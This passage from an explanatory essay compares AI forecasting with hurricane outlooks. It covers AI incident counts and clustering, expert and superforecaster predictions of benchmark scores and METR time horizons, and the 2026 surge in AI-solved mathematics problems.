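For a month with 6 expected incidents, this gives a variance of 60, ten times the Poisson value. They assumed the figure of 1.5 rather than measuring how strongly deepfake incidents cluster, and they also tried values from 0.5 to 2. Even 0.5 would give a variance of 24, four times the Poisson value.

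Some changes are too large for modest clustering to explain. An observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, recorded 158 loss-of-control incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If incidents were independent and the rate hadn't changed, the two months would typically have differed by about 22, not 148. Even if incidents always came in batches of 12, the increase would be about twice the typical difference. Either the rate of incidents or the way the observatory found them had probably changed.

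### Forecasts that change behaviour

Predicting a hurricane season has no effect on the number of storms, but a forecast of AI incidents could prompt companies to add safeguards or regulators to restrict a product. If those measures prevented the predicted incidents, the forecast would score badly. The forecast could also draw journalists' attention to a problem and raise the number of reports.

People already respond to incidents in ways that change the count. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its self-driving operations. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months of such crises. Deepfake incidents stayed high after 2022, which they attribute to no company or regulator being able to recall software that thousands of people had already copied.

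Publicity can also raise the count quickly. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, The Guardian ran an article that described the post as a study. Such coverage can lead to more searches and submissions, which raise the count even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

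### The few published forecasts

Published forecasts of the total number of AI incidents are very rare, and none has a long enough record to show skill. A hackathon team fitted a Poisson model to the AI Incident Database and forecast 302 incidents for 2025. The first published total was 362, so the forecast was 60 too low. A forecast that assumed continued growth would have missed by 2. In tests on 2022, 2023 and 2024, the model had missed by between 5% and 19%. The team had widened its uncertainty ranges until they contained all three outcomes, so the tests couldn't show whether the ranges were reliable.

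The same model forecasts 1,902 incidents in 2030, with a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500. If the count kept growing by 55% a year from 362, it would reach about 3,200. Growth may well slow before then, but a range that excludes five more years of the recent trend looks too narrow. Over five years, a difference of ten percentage points in annual growth changes the count far more than Poisson noise, which would be only about 2% of a count that large.

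Questions on forecasting platforms tend to be about particular events. *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* asks which kinds of incident will happen, and *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* asks about a single disaster, counting each death as $10 million of damage. These questions may be more useful to someone preparing for a catastrophe than a total that mixes deaths with fake advertisements. But a yes-or-no question about a rare disaster reveals very little about a forecaster's skill. If the true chance is 5% a year, forecasters who say 5% and 10% will both usually see nothing happen, and it would take well over a century of yearly forecasts to tell reliably which was right.

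## Forecasting jumps in AI capability

Forecasters have sometimes accurately predicted AI's scores on standard tests a year ahead, but their errors have usually been underestimates. They did much worse at predicting AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. In the six months to early December, AI systems and the people using them resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

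### Scores, dates and counts

Some forecasters predict how well the best AI system will score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, by a given date. Others predict when AI will pass a threshold, such as solving a famous problem. Forecasters can also predict the number of breakthroughs in a period, which is the closest equivalent of a hurricane count.

A jump is a departure from the earlier trend that is large enough to measure. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, looks like one. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Over the next year the score rose to 40.7%. The odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) therefore rose about 15-fold with o3, but only about twofold in the year that followed.

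Other apparent jumps are too uncertain to confirm. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a rise from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the newer model's would have been 6.4 hours. That is inside the interval, so the model may have been far ahead of the trend or almost exactly on it.

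### The survey for 2025

The best-documented set of one-year forecasts comes from a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 respondents' median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error |
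|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |

The medians for the four percentage scores have a skill score of +0.88 against a forecast of no change. No change is a very weak baseline for something that rises every year, as repeating last year's count was for AI incidents. A trend line would be a fairer baseline, but the survey did not include one. Epoch AI suspects that ignoring the trend contributed to the largest miss. Some respondents who gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts said only that the test was hard, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores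 for hacking ability.

The results are weaker evidence of skill than five independent tests would be, because scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. The respondents were also unusual. Most learned of the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the medians combine forecasts made before and after a jump, like an average of April and August hurricane outlooks.

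The same people forecast revenue of $16 billion a year for three leading AI companies, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times. Even with the right starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Experts against trend lines

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The panel has mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached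 33% soon after the survey closed.

That miss looks less dramatic because the test was small. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's article, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, a 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%. The experts may have been wrong about AI's ability by much less than the score suggests. But they were forecasting the score, and a good range would have allowed for the noise in such a small test.

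*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a starting value of 1.5 hours for METR's 80% time horizon on 20 April 2026. This horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires success on 80% of tasks. If it doubled every 196 days, the pace that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the 50% horizon from 2019 to 2025, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year. The panel's median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

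Drawing the trend line also takes judgement. METR's seven-month doubling time held when the group re-estimated it with new tasks, but that check reused the old measurements for the earliest models. Progress since 2024 has been faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

In January 2026 Cotra had to choose between these trends. From 5 hours in November 2025, the slower trend implies about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and the faster one about 60. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. A month later Cotra thought the end-of-2026 figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

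Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes a similar admission. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster recent one, and the faster one continued. The table shows how some of these forecasts for the end of 2026 had fared before the year was over:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | When made | Earlier level | Median forecast | Already reached |
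|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | August 2025 | 24% in December 2024 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Hard (experts) | November–December 2025 | 7% | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR 50% horizon (Cotra) | January 2026 | 5 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours in February 2026 |
| METR 80% horizon (experts) | April–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

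These results are no evidence that experts beat trend lines. Their median forecast for the 80% horizon was below even the slower trend, and Cotra adjusted the trend upward, but not by enough. Simple extrapolation would have helped, but a forecaster would have had to use the recent trend instead of the long-run one to keep up.

Forecasters had made errors in the same direction before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it the most. Todd finds that in more recent forecasts superforecasters were again the most cautious, AI experts were somewhat less so, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

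These misses are correlated, because a year of fast AI progress makes nearly every forecast too low, as a busy hurricane season does. The misses show that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but not that forecasters always will.

### Dates that came early

A forecast of a date usually resolves only once, so it is weaker evidence of skill than a series of scores. Several such forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

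Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for probabilities instead of a date. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The first two figures are close to what past frequency implies. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. At that rate, the Poisson chance that anyone solves at least one more, with or without AI, is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

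Many of the panel's sceptics cited this frequency. More optimistic members pointed to AI's results in mathematics competitions and to Google DeepMind's work on one of the problems, and a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster says that the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than another, but adds that its difficulty can be judged only by how accurate the forecasts are.

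Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this outcome doesn't refute the experts. The wording of a question can matter as much as its probability. The Metaculus question requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof, so Alpöge's joint work with AI would not count. Some LEAP members gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

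The experts also forecast slower progress than the trend implies for a milestone AI has not yet reached. In spring 2026, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's slower trend reaches eight hours in August 2027 and its faster trend in January 2027.

Thresholds with a one-year deadline are easier to score. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three related questions are far too few to measure skill, but the forecasts were clearly less successful than the same group's benchmark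 medians.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Open problems in mathematics once had something like a climatology. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated how long they had stayed open. They fitted a constant rate well, with half resolved after 117 years. For 100 open problems, this works out at

100 × ln 2 ÷ 117 = 0.6 resolutions a year

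The estimate has biases, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, and especially hard ones may be more famous. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar past rate using a different list, the 100 open problems that mathematicians discussed most. Of these, 32 were resolved in the latest six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, so the average over those 34 years was at most 0.9 a year. A forecaster using either figure would have expected none or one in six months.

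Suppose the forecaster had been much bolder and used the record of four a year as the normal rate. The expected number for six months would then be two, and the Poisson probability of 32 or more is

e^(−2) × (2^32/32! + 2^33/33! + …) ≈ 2 × 10^(−27)

By the same test, Colorado State's worst spring miss, in 2005, had a probability of 1 in 4,900. Chance cannot plausibly explain the mathematics count.

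The Poisson figure exaggerates the case because the solutions were not independent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on a single day in October 2026. One model had produced them from about 4,000 open problems. The method behind one solution can also help solve other problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometrical conjecture from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later human researchers used the core of the model's proof to disprove another major conjecture.

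If solutions at the historical rate had always come in batches of 16, the chance of 32 or more in six months would be 0.7%. With batches of 32, it would be 6%, which is not especially rare. But no earlier year had more than four solutions, so the arrival of such large batches was a change in the process that produced them. Forecasts from past frequency failed because AI had raised the rate, not because the old rate happened to produce an unusual half-year.

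A good forecast made just before the change would have given little warning of it. On Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI*, 118 forecasters predicted how many of Epoch AI's selected open problems AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. They gave a 63% chance to one or fewer, which was correct, 29% to exactly two, and 8% to more. The Decoder dates the flood of results from May 2026.

The rise in the rate was easy to detect once it had happened. Thirty-two solutions in six months is an average of 5.3 a month. If solutions had arrived independently at that pace, the first month would have had a 78% chance of at least equaling the old record for a year. An observer of mathematics could have found the error in the old rate within weeks, whereas forecasters of very strong El Niño seasons may need 75 years to find an error in theirs.

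Knowing the new rate still doesn't settle the next forecast. Unlike a hurricane season, which doesn't use up the next season's storms, each round of solutions leaves fewer problems to solve. At most 68 of the 100 problems remain, and they may be harder than the ones already solved. If AI resolved the same share of them over the next six months, the number resolved would drop to 22 or fewer without any loss of ability.

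The total also depends on what counts as a solution. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of its 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A forecaster could be right about AI's progress and still miss the count by a wide margin if the rule for partial solutions were unclear.

### Whether compute is like El Niño

Forecasters can anticipate some changes in the hurricane rate because they can see El Niño developing. The obvious candidates for a similar signal in AI are compute (the amount of calculation that developers use to train and run models) and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get better results from the same compute.

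*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the case for forecasting from trends. Scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its compute, have held over several orders of magnitude, and forecasters can check trends in compute, benchmark scores and task length against one another. Todd's record offers some support. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would continue through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have continued so far, but Todd's figures for what they would achieve were mostly too low, much as hurricane forecasters in August 2026 foresaw a strong El Niño but underestimated its effect.

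*METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes a more demanding prediction, that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly as it did from a small base. A leading indicator should support this kind of forecast, because it provides a reason for the trend to change and a rough date. METR's results from the first months of 2026 gave no sign of a slowdown.

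Past forecasts provide some of the evidence against comparing compute's role in AI to El Niño's role in hurricanes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had overestimated the growth of compute but underestimated progress on benchmarks. If the comparison held, forecasters who overestimated compute would usually overestimate benchmark progress too. Better algorithms could explain why they didn't, but researchers largely infer algorithmic progress from the performance it produces, so it is much easier to credit a jump to better algorithms afterwards than to predict them.

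Compute has only grown, while the Pacific alternates between El Niño and La Niña. Any two quantities that rise every year will be strongly correlated, even if neither drives the other. The Atlantic's shift in 1995 created a milder form of this problem for hurricane hindcasts. A proper test would be whether unusually fast growth in compute precedes unusually fast progress, but a handful of years of AI measurements is too few to tell.

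*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates capability directly and acknowledges that its method ignores the causes of the trend. It notes that progress could slow, or speed up if AI systems start accelerating AI research. The compute trend is a reasonable basis for expecting continued progress over a year or so, but nobody has yet shown that it can forecast when a jump will happen.

### Which methods carry over

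AI forecasts can be scored in much the same way as hurricane outlooks. A forecast of benchmark scores needs a baseline, and because the scores keep rising, the baseline should be a trend line fixed in advance. Ideally there should be two trend lines, one long-run and one recent, because the gap between them was larger than most of the experts' adjustments.

Forecast ranges matter even more for AI capability than for hurricanes. Cotra's middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours excluded the 60 hours implied by the faster trend, although that trend was already visible. Todd reports that the outcome fell within the interval for three of five formal forecasts, and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to establish calibration, but the other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress.

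Retrospective tests deserve the same distrust as hurricane hindcasts. Anyone who now starts METR's faster trend in 2024 has chosen that year after seeing the data. Tests of human forecasters have a related weakness. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about AI-related advances correctly, compared with 52.5% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But many of the advances had already happened. The researchers told participants to skip any they recognized, but participants could still use what they had learned since then about the general pace of AI.

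Hurricane outlooks are easy to judge because they are repeated every year with the same definition of a hurricane. AI forecasts are harder to repeat in this way because benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and by February 2026 one model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Companies also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so a score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

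*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly addresses this problem by placing many models and tests on one scale, so a forecast can outlast any single test. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, and would score around 4.4 in October 2028 if the trend continued. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also announced that the 2025 survey's organizers have repeated it for 2026. This gives forecasters of AI capability a second year of forecasts to score, compared with 43 hurricane seasons for Colorado State.
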